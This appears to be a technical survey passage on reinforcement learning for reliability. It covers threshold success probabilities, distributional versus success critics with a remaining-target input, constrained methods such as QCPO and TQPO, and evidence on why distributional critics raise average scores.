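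Adding a decision to the two-step task shows what can go wrong if a threshold agent does the same. After the first payoff, the agent can now either leave, with an 80% chance of receiving 2, or continue to the choice between the sure 3 and the gamble. If it continues, the correct choice is the sure 3 after a 4 and the gamble after a 0. A critic without the remaining target as an input pools these cases and predicts that continuing returns 3 in 50% of runs, 6 in 20% and 0 in 30%. After a 4, the agent needs 2 more, so the critic estimates a 70% chance of success from continuing. The true chance is 100%, but the agent leaves because of the low estimate, and succeeds 80% of the time.

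Ordinary critics are still useful if each one describes a fixed policy. If a designer has learned the return distributions of several policies, the agent can follow, at each step, the one most likely to earn the remaining target. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals, and their proof covers the threshold probability in tasks of limited length. In the two-step task, always taking the 3 succeeds in 50% of runs and always gambling in 40%, but switching between them according to the remaining target succeeds in 70%. The designer doesn't have to know the threshold when training the critics. The combined policy is not always the best possible one, because the agent compares only what the existing policies would achieve.

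### Which objectives the augmented state can handle

To find the best policy, the planner repeats the backward recursion on the augmented state, choosing the highest-scoring action for each pair of state and remaining target. Ávila Pires and colleagues identify three conditions on the objective under which this method works.

Indifference to mixtures means that if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another at every augmented state, it still does so after averaging over a random choice of state. This property plays the role that independence plays in the earlier theory. Any objective that is the average of a function of the margin has this property, including the threshold probability and the expected shortfall.

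Indifference to γ means that shrinking all margins by the discount factor cannot reverse a preference. The threshold probability has this property because shrinking a margin doesn't change its sign. This holds only if the designer puts the whole threshold into the starting value of b. An agent that instead maximises the chance of beating b by at least 1 would count a margin of 1.05 as a success, but one step of discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces that margin to 0.945, which the agent would count as a failure.

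The translation property has no counterpart here, since the remaining target already accounts for past rewards. In tasks with a limited number of steps, these two conditions are sufficient for the planner to find an optimal policy. They are also necessary, in the sense that if an objective violates either one, acting greedily on an optimal return distribution gives a suboptimal policy in some task. The threshold probability meets both conditions, so in these tasks the planner needs only as many rounds as the task has steps to find a policy with the highest possible success rate.

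If tasks can go on forever and γ is below 1, the theory adds a third condition, Lipschitz continuity, which requires the objective to differ between two distributions by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. After n rounds, the planner's estimate of the best score is then off by at most Lγⁿ times the largest distance between its starting guess and any policy's return distribution. For the expected shortfall (L = 1), with γ = 0.99 and a starting distance of 100, about 690 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.1. This guarantee doesn't cover the threshold probability, because it has no finite L.

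CVaR fails the mixture condition, but it can still be optimised indirectly. Minimising the expected shortfall from a fixed starting target meets all three conditions, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula converts the shortfall into a CVaR at the best starting target. Ávila Pires and colleagues solve the shortfall problem for all starting targets at once, then search a grid for the best one.

### Postponing success for ever

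Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which the missing guarantee matters. In the starting state, the agent can act, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor γ is below 1, and the objective is to maximize the probability that the return is greater than 0.

Acting at once succeeds with certainty. A perfect critic of the policy that acts at once also gives waiting one step a success probability of 100%, because the return is then γ, which is still above 0. The two actions therefore tie. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it faces the same tie at every step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. Planning doesn't fix this, even if it starts from the optimal distribution. Each round still computes a success probability of 100%, but the resulting policy never succeeds.

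An agent that maximises the mean does not have this problem here, because acting now is worth 1 and acting one step later is worth only γ. The threshold probability is the same in both cases as long as the return stays above the threshold.

The threshold's size also matters. If the agent needs a return of at least 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the remaining target grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each wait. Acting after six waits returns 0.53 and acting after seven returns 0.48, so a perfect critic prefers acting once the agent has waited six times. With a threshold of "more than 0", the remaining target stays at 0, so the critic never comes to prefer acting over waiting. Setting a deadline and including the time left in the state removes the problem for every threshold, because waiting at the last step fails.

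Whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary remains open. Ávila Pires and colleagues conjecture that endless tasks require some form of continuity, but the threshold probability jumps at the threshold.

### Success with certainty

Some requirements allow no failures. The matching objective is 1 if the return reaches the threshold with probability one, and 0 otherwise. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that distributional planning on the augmented state can optimise this objective in undiscounted tasks with a limited number of steps. They also prove that no reward signal can express it, even one that depends on the remaining target.

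Expected reward cannot reproduce this criterion because it averages over outcomes. If a policy produces a bad outcome with probability p and a good one otherwise, its expected reward falls in proportion to p. The criterion is 1 when p is zero and 0 otherwise, so a policy that fails once in a million runs scores the same as one that always fails.

The all-or-nothing criterion, which scores a policy 0 unless success is certain, is the clearest theoretical case in which the full distribution does something a scalar critic cannot, but its practical value is small. The expected shortfall below the threshold is zero exactly when success is certain, so minimising it finds a policy that never fails if one exists, and an ordinary reward on the augmented state can express that objective. The two criteria differ only where no policy can guarantee success, and there the all-or-nothing criterion gives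 no guidance. In the two-step task, no policy reaches 6 with certainty, so every policy scores 0 at the start. After a 4, the criterion correctly selects the sure 3. After a 0, both options score 0, so the overall success rate is 50% or 70%, depending on how the agent breaks the tie.

The criterion also requires a critic that can tell zero from nearly zero, which a quantile head with a few hundred atoms cannot do.

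### Results in gridworlds and Pong

To test the approach with a neural network, Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN (pronounced "din"). It is QR-DQN with the remaining target as an extra input, and it picks the action with the best average score over the predicted atoms. In their first experiments, on small gridworlds, it learned from about two million steps, with γ = 0.997 by default. Each run began with a random target. This was essential because the network would otherwise train on too few combinations of state and target.

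In one test the agent had to produce a requested return by combining visits to a cell with reward 2 and a cell with reward −1. Each training run used one network for all requests. Averaged over 30 runs, the return was 6.95 when 7 was requested and −7.87 when −8 was requested. In a variant with γ = ½, the agent matched requests for 1, ½, ¼ and so on almost exactly by waiting until discounting had reduced a reward to the right size.

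Another gridworld had a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3, surrounded by cells that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. When the researchers set a low CVaR level, the agent went to the safe exit, and it chose the risky one more often as the level rose. In some runs, however, it collected nothing, which is a poor result at any level of risk aversion. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain that errors in the critic can make every action appear to meet the target. The agent then picks at random while the remaining target grows with each step, until it is out of reach. This is the same waiting problem as before, with estimation errors creating the ties between actions.

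Ties also appeared when a target was no longer achievable. In a gridworld that rewards risk-seeking, the riskiest path crosses three cells that each give a reward of 1.5 with probability ½, so it returns about 4.5 in one run out of eight. An agent that always followed this path would also return 0 in one run out of eight, but DηN did so in only about 3% of runs, because of ties rather than caution. Once a cell had given no reward, the top return was impossible, all actions looked equally good, and the agent moved at random, which sometimes led it to a cell with a guaranteed reward. A threshold objective likewise gives the agent no reason to limit its losses once the threshold is out of reach.

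In the hardest gridworld, the agent had to finish quickly while collecting at least a set amount, with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortfall. When the required amount was 1, the agent collected 1.41 on average but still fell short by 0.20 on average, because surpluses in some runs don't offset shortfalls in others. It also took 11.6 steps when 8 were enough. Raising the penalty to 500 almost eliminated the shortfalls but made the agent overcautious with other required amounts. When it was allowed to lose up to 7, the agent's average rose from 3.4 steps to 6.0, although the fastest route took 3. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the large penalty magnifies small errors in the critic.

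They then trained the agent on the Atari game Pong, where winning a point gives a reward of 1 and losing one gives −1, and asked it to reach specific discounted scores.

| Requested return | Average return | Average distance from the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent could lose by a chosen margin more easily than it could win by a large one. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the failure at 4 to a lack of training data with scores that high. The remaining target doesn't affect the game, so a recorded transition is valid for any target. Before each update, the researchers replaced the recorded targets with random ones. Without this relabelling, they could not reproduce the other results.

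They also had to cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. At 15 actions a second and γ = 0.997, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only 0.32, and a point scored after a minute by 0.07. After the first minute, the agent's actions hardly affect the objective.

In these experiments, the agent minimised its distance from a target or its shortfall, or maximised its excess over a target. These objectives all change gradually with the return, and none is a threshold probability. Threshold probabilities would probably be harder for this agent, because its predictions are too coarse to distinguish between reliable actions. DηN used 128 equally weighted atoms in the gridworlds and 100 in Pong, so failure rates below about 0.4% in the gridworlds and 0.5% in Pong can appear as zero. If one action fails in 0.05% of runs and another in 0.3%, the agent may estimate both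 rates as zero and choose between the actions at random, although only the first meets a 99.9% requirement.

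## Training on success probability directly

An agent can learn how likely it is to reach a threshold without learning a return distribution. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of each run that reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The mean of this reward is the success probability, so a critic that outputs a single number per action can predict it, and an agent that maximises the mean also maximises reliability. The state must still include how much more return the agent needs to reach the threshold.

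### The recursion for a success probability

Let q(s, a, ρ) be the highest achievable probability of success after action a in state s, where ρ is the remaining target (called b in the previous section). It satisfies

$$q(s,a,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\,q\!\left(s',a',\frac{\rho-r}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

When s′ ends the task, the term in brackets is 1 if the new remaining target is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise. If rewards can't be negative, the run can stop with a success as soon as the remaining target reaches 0. The discount factor appears only in the update of the target and does not multiply q, because a late success counts as much as an early one.

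In the two-step task from the previous section, the agent needs a total of 6. Each entry q in the table is a single probability. After a first reward of 4, ρ is 2, so the sure 3 has q = 1 and the gamble has q = 0.4. After a first reward of 0, ρ is 6, so the sure 3 has q = 0 and the gamble has q = 0.4. The value at the start is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is the best possible success rate.

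*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses the same construction for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The augmented problem has an ordinary expected-reward objective, so standard dynamic programming solves it, and there is an optimal policy that does not randomise.

### Target levels and on-time arrival

The 1990s papers on threshold probabilities, such as White's and Bouakiz and Kebir's on target levels, studied the same problem. Wu and Lin mentioned the dependence on the remaining target in their title, *Minimizing risk models in Markov decision processes with policies depending on target values*. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* cites their paper alongside White's.

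Transport researchers arrived at the same recursion while studying how to reach a destination on time, where the remaining target is the time left. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) distinguishes a route fixed in advance from one the traveller chooses during the trip. The two are equally good if travel times are certain, but otherwise a traveller who can respond to delays may be on time more often.

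*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) describes an employee who wants to reach work within 40 minutes with 95% probability. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The car takes 71 minutes one time in ten, which is too often. The train takes 37 minutes in total nine times in ten and is otherwise delayed. A plan that starts with the train therefore needs a backup that arrives on time on at least half of the delayed mornings.

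The paper solves such problems by copying each location once for every possible amount of time spent so far. The number of copies grows with the deadline, so a 40-minute limit needs about 40 copies of each location if time is counted in minutes and 2,400 if it is counted in seconds. The paper describes this growth as essentially optimal, given how hard the problem is in general.

Some algorithms for threshold probabilities don't adjust the target for rewards already received. Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, store a binned return distribution for every state and pick the action with the highest probability of a return above a level α, using the same α everywhere. They test this on a can-collecting robot with γ = 0.8. When its battery is low, searching gives a reward of 0.9 with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot must be rescued,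 for a reward of −1. Waiting gives 0.4 per step, so waiting forever returns exactly 2. At α = 1.8 the algorithm correctly waits, and at α = 2.2 it searches. After one successful search, waiting from then on would guarantee a total of 0.9 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5. But the algorithm still compares the return from that point with 2.2, so it keeps searching and risks an unnecessary rescue.

### R2L

Farhi applies the recursion to modern reinforcement learning under the name R2L, for reliable reinforcement learning. The algorithm is standard Q-learning on the augmented state, which moves a table entry towards a bootstrapped target after every step. Entries where the threshold has already been met stay fixed at 1. Farhi argues that any existing algorithm can solve the problem in this form, and also trains a neural-network version.

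Unlike the recursion above, the published one multiplies the next value by γ and passes on ρ − r instead of (ρ − r)/γ. The two are identical when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the published algorithm counts rewards without discounting and maximises the mean of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps until success. This mean is the probability of succeeding before a random deadline, as Chatterjee and colleagues showed, not the probability of reaching the threshold.

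This affects Farhi's experiments, which use γ = 0.99. The task is to cross a road grid within a time budget, and each road taken is one step. Suppose one route arrives on time in 97% of runs, and another, with two more roads, in 98.5%. The two extra steps multiply the longer route's value by 0.99², so the values are in the ratio 0.97 to 0.965, and the agent prefers the route that fails twice as often. The values are also too low to read as probabilities. From the far corner of a 5 × 5 grid, eight roads from the destination, certain arrival has a value of 0.92.

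On this grid, the mean travel time of each road was between 1 and 5 and its standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. After training, the estimated chance of crossing from corner to corner was below 50% for budgets up to 20 and close to 100% from 23. From the centre, the best first move changed from down to right once the budget exceeded about 17. The policy therefore responds to the remaining time, but the task has little randomness. The standard deviation of total travel time over eight roads is at most 1.4, so only a narrow range of budgets involves any risk.

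Farhi trained the neural-network version on grids from 10 × 10 to 60 × 60, taking 44 minutes to 16.5 hours. For these grids, Farhi reports training times, episode lengths and travel times, but not on-time rates. Farhi also doesn't compare the method with an agent that minimises average travel time, or with the exact solutions that transport researchers have for this problem. So the experiments don't show how much the method improves reliability.

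Farhi considers distributional methods well suited to reliability because they give access to quantiles and CVaR. The paper suggests combining them with R2L but does not test them. It also treats q, as a function of ρ, as one minus a cumulative distribution function, which gives a "price of reliability". In one illustration, increasing the time budget from 80 to 90 raises the best chance of arriving on time from 36% to 84%.

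This curve is useful for choosing a threshold, but it is generally not the return distribution of any single policy, because each point may come from a different policy. In the two-step task, the best chance of a total of at least 3 is 100%, and the best chance of at least 6 is 70%, but no policy achieves both. To reach 6 in 70% of runs, the agent must gamble after a 0, which leaves it with a total of 0 in the other 30%.

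### Policy gradients and success critics

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly and doesn't need a critic. For a threshold, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P(G\ge c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbf{1}\{G\ge c\}-p\right)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the indicator 1{G ≥ c} is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The update makes the actions in a successful run more likely and those in a failed run less likely. The baseline p can be any constant, such as the current success rate, and reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. Pass/fail training of language models uses the same form. The formula is correct for any policy class, but a policy that doesn't see its past rewards still cannot exceed 50% success in the two-step task.

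A critic for this reward predicts a probability p̂. A sigmoid function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, keeps it in range. A natural loss is the cross-entropy

$$-y\log\hat p-(1-y)\log(1-\hat p)$$

where y is the outcome of the run, or the critic's own prediction at the next step when it bootstraps. Like cross-entropy, squared error is lowest on average at the true success probability, but it learns much more slowly from rare failures. Suppose the critic predicts 0.999 and the run fails. The gradient with respect to the score is p̂ − y = 0.999 under cross-entropy. Under squared error it is 2(p̂ − y)p̂(1 − p̂), or about 0.002, so the failure barely changes the critic.

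With an undiscounted pass/fail reward, this critic is identical to a categorical head with two grid values, 0 and 1.

### Where a success reward gives no guidance

The main weakness of this reward is that most runs provide little information when success is very rare or very common. If a policy succeeds in 99.9% of runs and the baseline is 0.999, a success has a weight of 0.001 in the gradient and a failure has a weight of −0.999. Nearly all the information comes from the one run in 1,000 that fails. About 90% of batches of 100 runs contain no failure, and if the baseline is the batch's own success rate, the update from such a batch is zero. The same happens at a success rate of 0.1%, where most batches contain no success. In both cases the success rate stays flat during training, which a designer could mistake for convergence.

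The agent also gets no credit for near misses. With a threshold of 6, improving from −100 to 5.9 doesn't change its score, so early in training it has no signal to guide its improvement.

An agent that has fallen behind can become reckless. Suppose it still needs 6 and must choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 6 with probability 1% and loses 1,000 otherwise. It gambles, because the sure 3 gives it no chance of success. Once the target is completely out of reach, all actions tie, as they did for DηN. The success rate doesn't show how far failed runs fall short, so the designer should also track their average shortfall.

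Once the target is certain to be met, every action that keeps it certain has a value of 1. The agent then has no reason to earn more or to keep its surplus, so successful runs end barely above the threshold. A small change in the environment can turn many of these successes into failures. Breaking ties in favour of the action with the higher mean return removes the indifference without lowering the success rate, provided the ties are exact. With an approximate critic, the designer has to decide how close two success probabilities must be to count as tied.

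An agent trained for a single threshold learns nothing reliable about other thresholds. If the designer changes the threshold from 6 to 7, they have to retrain the agent from scratch unless ρ is an input and the training targets covered the new value.

### Easier targets, smoother rewards and staged failures

Training on many targets helps with several of these problems. Farhi starts each episode with a random time budget, much as Ávila Pires and colleagues did with DηN's targets. Easy targets produce successes early on, when hard ones would produce none. Near misses also become useful, because a run that returned 5.9 is a success for every starting target up to 5.9. A Q-learning agent can replay the run with a lower target, using the same relabelling as DηN, but a plain policy gradient can't because the policy might have acted differently with that target.

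Another remedy is to penalise a total reward in proportion to how far it falls below the threshold t. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) scores a total x as x if it is at least t, and as x − λ(t − x) otherwise. The algorithm includes the accumulated reward in the state until that reward exceeds t. At each step, it gives the agent the change in score as a reward, so these rewards add up to the final score. Each unit of progress below t therefore earns 1 + λ immediately, which gives the agent a dense signal.

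However, this objective can give a less reliable policy a higher score. In the two-step task with t = 6, taking the sure 3 after a 0 scores 3 − 3λ, and the gamble scores 2.4 − 3.6λ on average. The sure 3 scores higher however large the penalty λ is, because the gamble has a lower average return and a larger expected shortfall. An agent trained on this objective therefore takes the sure 3 and succeeds in 50% of runs instead of 70%.

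A smoothed threshold can avoid this if it is narrow enough. Suppose the reward is the sigmoid of (G − c)/h, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 around c. In the two-step task, the policy that maximizes the expected value of this reward is also the most reliable one for widths h up to about 3. At larger widths, the maximizing policy takes the sure 3 after a 0. A designer can start with a wide curve, which gives more guidance, and narrow it during training. The right final width depends on the task, so the designer also needs to measure the true success rate.

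When failures are rare, the designer can make them more common in simulation and reweight the runs to correct for this, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 0.1% of runs, and the policy fails in half of those runs and no others, for a failure rate of 0.05%. On average, 1,000 ordinary rollouts would produce 0.5 failures. If the simulator raises the fault rate to 10%, about 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail. Weighting each faulty run by 0.1%/10% = 0.01 and every other run by 99.9%/90% = 1.11 keeps the estimate of the failure rate correct on average. Its relative standard error falls from about 140% to 14%.

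This only works for causes of failure that the designer knows about and can control. The weights also multiply if the simulator changes probabilities at every step. Doubling the chance of a bad event at each of 20 steps can produce weights that differ by a factor of a million between runs, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

### Limits on the failure rate

The Lagrangian method is the standard way to maximise the mean return under a cap on the failure probability. It subtracts a penalty from the mean return and raises the penalty's weight λ while the policy exceeds the cap. Many safe-learning algorithms cap the expected cost instead, because its gradient has the same form as that of the mean return, but this does not control the failure rate.

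In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) required that the total cost of a run exceed 15 in at most a fraction ε of runs. They trained on an equivalent but easier constraint, that the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost be at most 15. If every run costs 40 and training lowers this to 20, the quantile falls by half but the failure rate stays at 100%, so only the quantile reflects the improvement.

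The usual policy gradient doesn't apply to a quantile, because a quantile isn't an expected sum. Jung and colleagues add an artificial cost to each step so that the expected total of real and artificial costs approximates the quantile. Their algorithm, QCPO, computes the artificial costs by learning the cost distribution with a quantile critic and fitting a curve from the Weibull family, which covers a range of tail shapes, to its four highest quantiles. QCPO therefore trains on the constraint itself but still needs a distributional critic.

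Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on simulated robots that earn rewards for reaching goals and incur a cost of 1 for each step in which they touch an obstacle. An agent with a cap of 15 on the expected cost kept its average close to 15, but exceeded 15 in about 35% of runs. QCPO stayed close to its allowed failure rates of 10% and 20% in all three environments. A method that capped CVaR using a normal distribution met its limit in the simplest environment but not in the other two, although a CVaR cap is stricter in theory. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the normal distribution fitting the tail poorly.

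QCPO's theory assumes that the environment has no randomness and that costs are continuously distributed. Two of the environments broke the first assumption by placing new goals at random, and QCPO still worked. But the allowed failure rates were high. Jung and colleagues measured failure over the latest 100 episodes, which is enough to estimate a rate of 10% but not 0.1%. At 0.1%, QCPO would also have to extrapolate much further from its fitted tail.

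*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) argues that QCPO's approximation is biased and can make the agent too cautious. Its algorithm, TQPO, doesn't need a cost critic. TQPO estimates the quantile from each batch of runs, then uses the policy-gradient formula for a threshold event to penalise runs whose cost exceeds the current estimate. The published formula has the wrong sign and penalises the runs below the estimate. TQPO omits the probability density that appears in the true gradient of the quantile, because the density is positive and so changes only the length of the step.

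TQPO also corrects an imbalance in how the penalty weight λ is updated. Suppose the limit is 15 and the cost quantile early in training is 60. Each update then raises λ in proportion to 45, but even a perfectly safe policy lowers it only in proportion to 15. The weight therefore overshoots, and the agent stays overcautious for a long time. TQPO makes increases about ten times slower than decreases at the start of training and adjusts the ratio later. Li and colleagues report that it met its constraints with higher returns than earlier methods. However, a batch of 100 runs cannot locate the 99.9% quantile, because the highest cost in the batch is the estimate for every level above 99%. For very low failure rates, TQPO needs huge batches or an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution.

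A cap on the failure rate can also make it worthwhile to randomise, which is never necessary when the agent only maximises success. Suppose a safe policy never fails and has a mean return of 9, while a risky one fails in 3% of runs and has a mean return of 12. If the cap is 1%, an agent that picks the risky policy in one run out of three meets it with a mean return of 10. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), which requires a system to stay within safe states for ever with high probability, gives two reasons why standard algorithms don't apply directly: the best policy may need to randomise, and the best action can depend on the history as well as the current state.

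### Tasks without an end

A success critic has the same postponement problem described in the previous section. Its recursion can also have more than one solution. For example, if γ = 1 and the agent is stuck in a state where nothing happens and it earns nothing, the recursion reduces to q = q. A critic that starts at 0.5 in that state therefore stays there, although the true probability of success is 0.

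With γ below 1, the remaining target grows at every step. If the critic assigns a value of 0 to targets above the highest possible return, as R2L does, the error eventually disappears. For example, with γ = 0.99, a target of 1 and a highest return of 100, this takes about 460 steps. The extra γ in R2L's recursion also guarantees a unique solution, but it causes the bias towards early success.

One fix is to cut the task off after N steps. This has little effect on many criteria, but it can completely change a threshold probability. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) points out that the cut-off changes the discounted return of any run by at most γᴺ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, and that the mean, CVaR and two other risk measures change by a similarly small amount. But if the agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, its return is exactly 100, so it meets a threshold of 100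 with certainty. After any cut-off, the return is below 100 and the success probability is 0.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that a discounted cost exceeds a budget, and ensure that such errors can only overstate this probability. Their recursion tracks the remaining budget, rounding the starting budget down and each cost up, and sets aside an allowance for costs after the cut-off. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 and an allowance of 0.01, the cut-off comes after 922 steps.

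When the algorithm has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, it uses the worst case among all models that fit the data. The guarantee covers every policy at once, including one that the designer chooses after seeing the data. This avoids the selection problem of testing many policies and keeping the one without failures.

A policy whose costs often land just inside the budget can fail the rounded test even if the transition probabilities are known exactly. The theory also assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, and solving it may be slow. The number of samples needed for each state-action pair grows as 1/((1 − γ)m²), where m is the margin by which a policy beats the allowed failure rate. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For a policy that fails in 0.05% of runs when the limit is 0.1%, with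 γ = 0.99, this is on the order of 400 million samples per pair.

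## Comparing the two approaches

A distributional critic and a success critic can use the same network, data and augmented state, and a fair comparison keeps them the same. Otherwise the designer may credit the critic with a gain that came from an extra input, such as the rise from 50% to 70% success when the agent in the two-step task sees its remaining target. With these held the same, the two approaches differ in the critic's output, its loss function and what the agent maximises. How much these differences matter depends on how many values the return can take.

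### When the return is 0 or 1

If the undiscounted return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its whole distribution comes down to one number, the success probability p. Every other summary follows from p. The mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\delta}\right)$$

At the 1% level, a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a CVaR of 0.9, and one that succeeds 99.8% of the time has a CVaR of 0.8. Ranking policies by CVaR therefore never reverses their order by success rate, but it ties all policies that fail in 1% of runs or more.

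Bootstrapping doesn't add anything either, because the success probability follows the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean. If a distributional head trains better than a scalar critic, the reason must be the loss function or how the network represents its output.

Some critics with a categorical output don't predict a return distribution. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) tested two methods that compute an ordinary scalar target and then spread it over a grid of values. Two-hot encoding splits the target between the two nearest grid values. HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on the target and gives each grid value the area under the curve in the interval around it.

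Suppose an action always leads to a state with a 90% chance of success, and the grid runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. C51's target puts 90% probability on a return of 1 and 10% on a return of 0, while the two-hot target puts all the probability on 0.9. Both have the correct mean, but reading P(G ≥ 1) from the two-hot head gives 0 instead of 90%. With HL-Gauss or two-hot encoding, the success probability is the mean of the output, and the spread around it doesn't measure how often the policy fails.

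### When the return can take many values

With dense rewards, the return distribution contains more information than its mean. In the two-step task, the best policy for a threshold of 6 gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the guaranteed 3 after a 4. It returns 7 in 50% of runs, 6 in 20% and 0 in 30%.

| Threshold | Success rate of the policy chosen for 6 | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
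| 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% |

A perfect distributional critic of this policy gives the whole middle column without further training. That saves work if the policy is already in use and the designer wants to know which guarantees the policy can support, or if a customer asks for a stricter threshold. The right-hand column requires different policies. At a threshold of 3 the agent should take the sure 3 after a 0, and at 10 it should gamble after a 4.

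In this task, the critic's predictions are enough to find these policies, because the agent makes only one decision and the critic predicts the outcome of each option. In a longer task, the predictions for early actions assume that the agent will keep aiming for 6 afterwards. Choosing the best early action for a threshold of 3 therefore requires new predictions and more training.

A success critic can also cover every threshold if it takes the remaining target ρ as an input. For a fixed policy, Farhi defines q(s, a, ρ) as the probability that the return is at least ρ. As a function of ρ, q contains the same information as the return distribution. The success critic needs no grid or atoms, so it has no projection error, but it can wrongly predict that a return of at least 7 is more likely than a return of at least 6. A categorical head can't make that mistake because it computes both chances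 by adding up non-negative probabilities.

Near misses help a distributional critic when failures are the extreme end of a gradual range of outcomes, as the earlier calculation with normally distributed returns showed. Its advantage over a success critic shrinks if the success critic trains on many targets.

Sometimes the designer cares about the average return and uses a threshold only to create a pass/fail signal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies agents that learn by imitating their own successful runs. It finds that such a threshold can speed improvement up to a point, but that one poorly aligned with the average return can make performance worse. Suppose one action always returns 9 and another returns 10 in 5% of runs and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 10, only the second action ever succeeds, so the agent learns to choose it and averages 0.5 instead of 9.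 If the job requires a return of 10, however, the second action is the right choice.

### Why distributional critics raise average scores

Much of the case for distributional critics rests on their high average scores. The evidence mostly suggests that these scores have causes other than knowing the return distribution, so they give less reason to expect that knowing it would also improve reliability.

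Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave identical transitions to two learners, one that stores means and one that stores categorical distributions. In a table, the distributional learner mixes a fraction α of the target into its old prediction. The mean of a mixture is the mixture of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{\text{new}}]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[Z]+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Z']\right)$$

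Before projection, the distributional learner's update changes the mean in the same way as the ordinary learner's update. Projection doesn't change the mean as long as the grid covers every possible return. If both learners start with the same means, they therefore have the same means after every transition, and agents that pick the action with the highest mean behave identically. Under these conditions, learning the distribution can't reduce the noise in the estimated means or help the agent find better actions.

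Lyle and colleagues prove the same result for linear function approximation, provided the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities. With a non-linear network, a single update can make the means differ. In their experiments on two small control tasks with fixed features, a scalar critic learned faster than a version of C51 and coped better with fewer features. When they replaced the features with a two-layer neural network, C51 generally did better, although both reached the same final score on the pole-balancing task.

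The equivalence doesn't cover quantile critics. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary learning with a method that keeps a table of 128 quantiles per state and averages them to estimate the mean. Across nine small environments, the quantile method was more accurate in all those with random transitions and much less accurate in the one with no randomness.

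Much of this difference comes from the size of the updates. With α = 0.1, a target 1,000 above the prediction moves an ordinary estimate by 100 but each quantile by less than 0.1, so quantile learning resists outliers. But when nothing is random, the ordinary learner can jump straight to the correct value, while the quantiles approach it in small steps.

Rowland, Tang and colleagues also tested whether the small updates were the whole explanation. They built a variant with the same kind of update but computed its targets from the mean at the next state, so its quantiles described only one step of randomness. This variant was generally less accurate than the full method, and its updates often had several times the variance. This is good evidence that learning the full return distribution can itself improve an estimate of the mean. Tens of quantiles were generally enough for this improvement,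 whereas a failure rate of 0.1% needs at least 500 equally weighted atoms to show up at all.

For C51, the loss function seems to matter more than modeling the return distribution. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on 60 Atari games with four losses. HL-Gauss, which doesn't model the return distribution, scored highest, followed by C51, squared error, and two-hot encoding. Keeping the categorical output but training it with squared error brought no gain, so most of the benefit came from the cross-entropy loss. When they removed one source of randomness, the 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action, HL-Gauss only matched squared error, and both beat C51.

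The cross-entropy loss also helped in tasks closer to pass/fail. In Wordle, a language model given a partly played game guessed the word on its next turn about 40% more often with HL-Gauss than with squared error. In a simulated task of grasping and lifting kitchen objects, HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67%.

### Recent comparisons

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports a clear drop in performance on three simulated locomotion tasks when a scalar critic replaces the distributional one. In *FLAG* (2026), the same change lowered the normalised return from 0.680 to 0.576 on a task in which a simulated dog learns to run, with five training runs per version and slightly overlapping confidence intervals. Ding and colleagues compared their diffusion critic with a scalar critic and five distributional ones, all with the same kind of actor. The diffusion critic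 did best overall, with three training runs per method.

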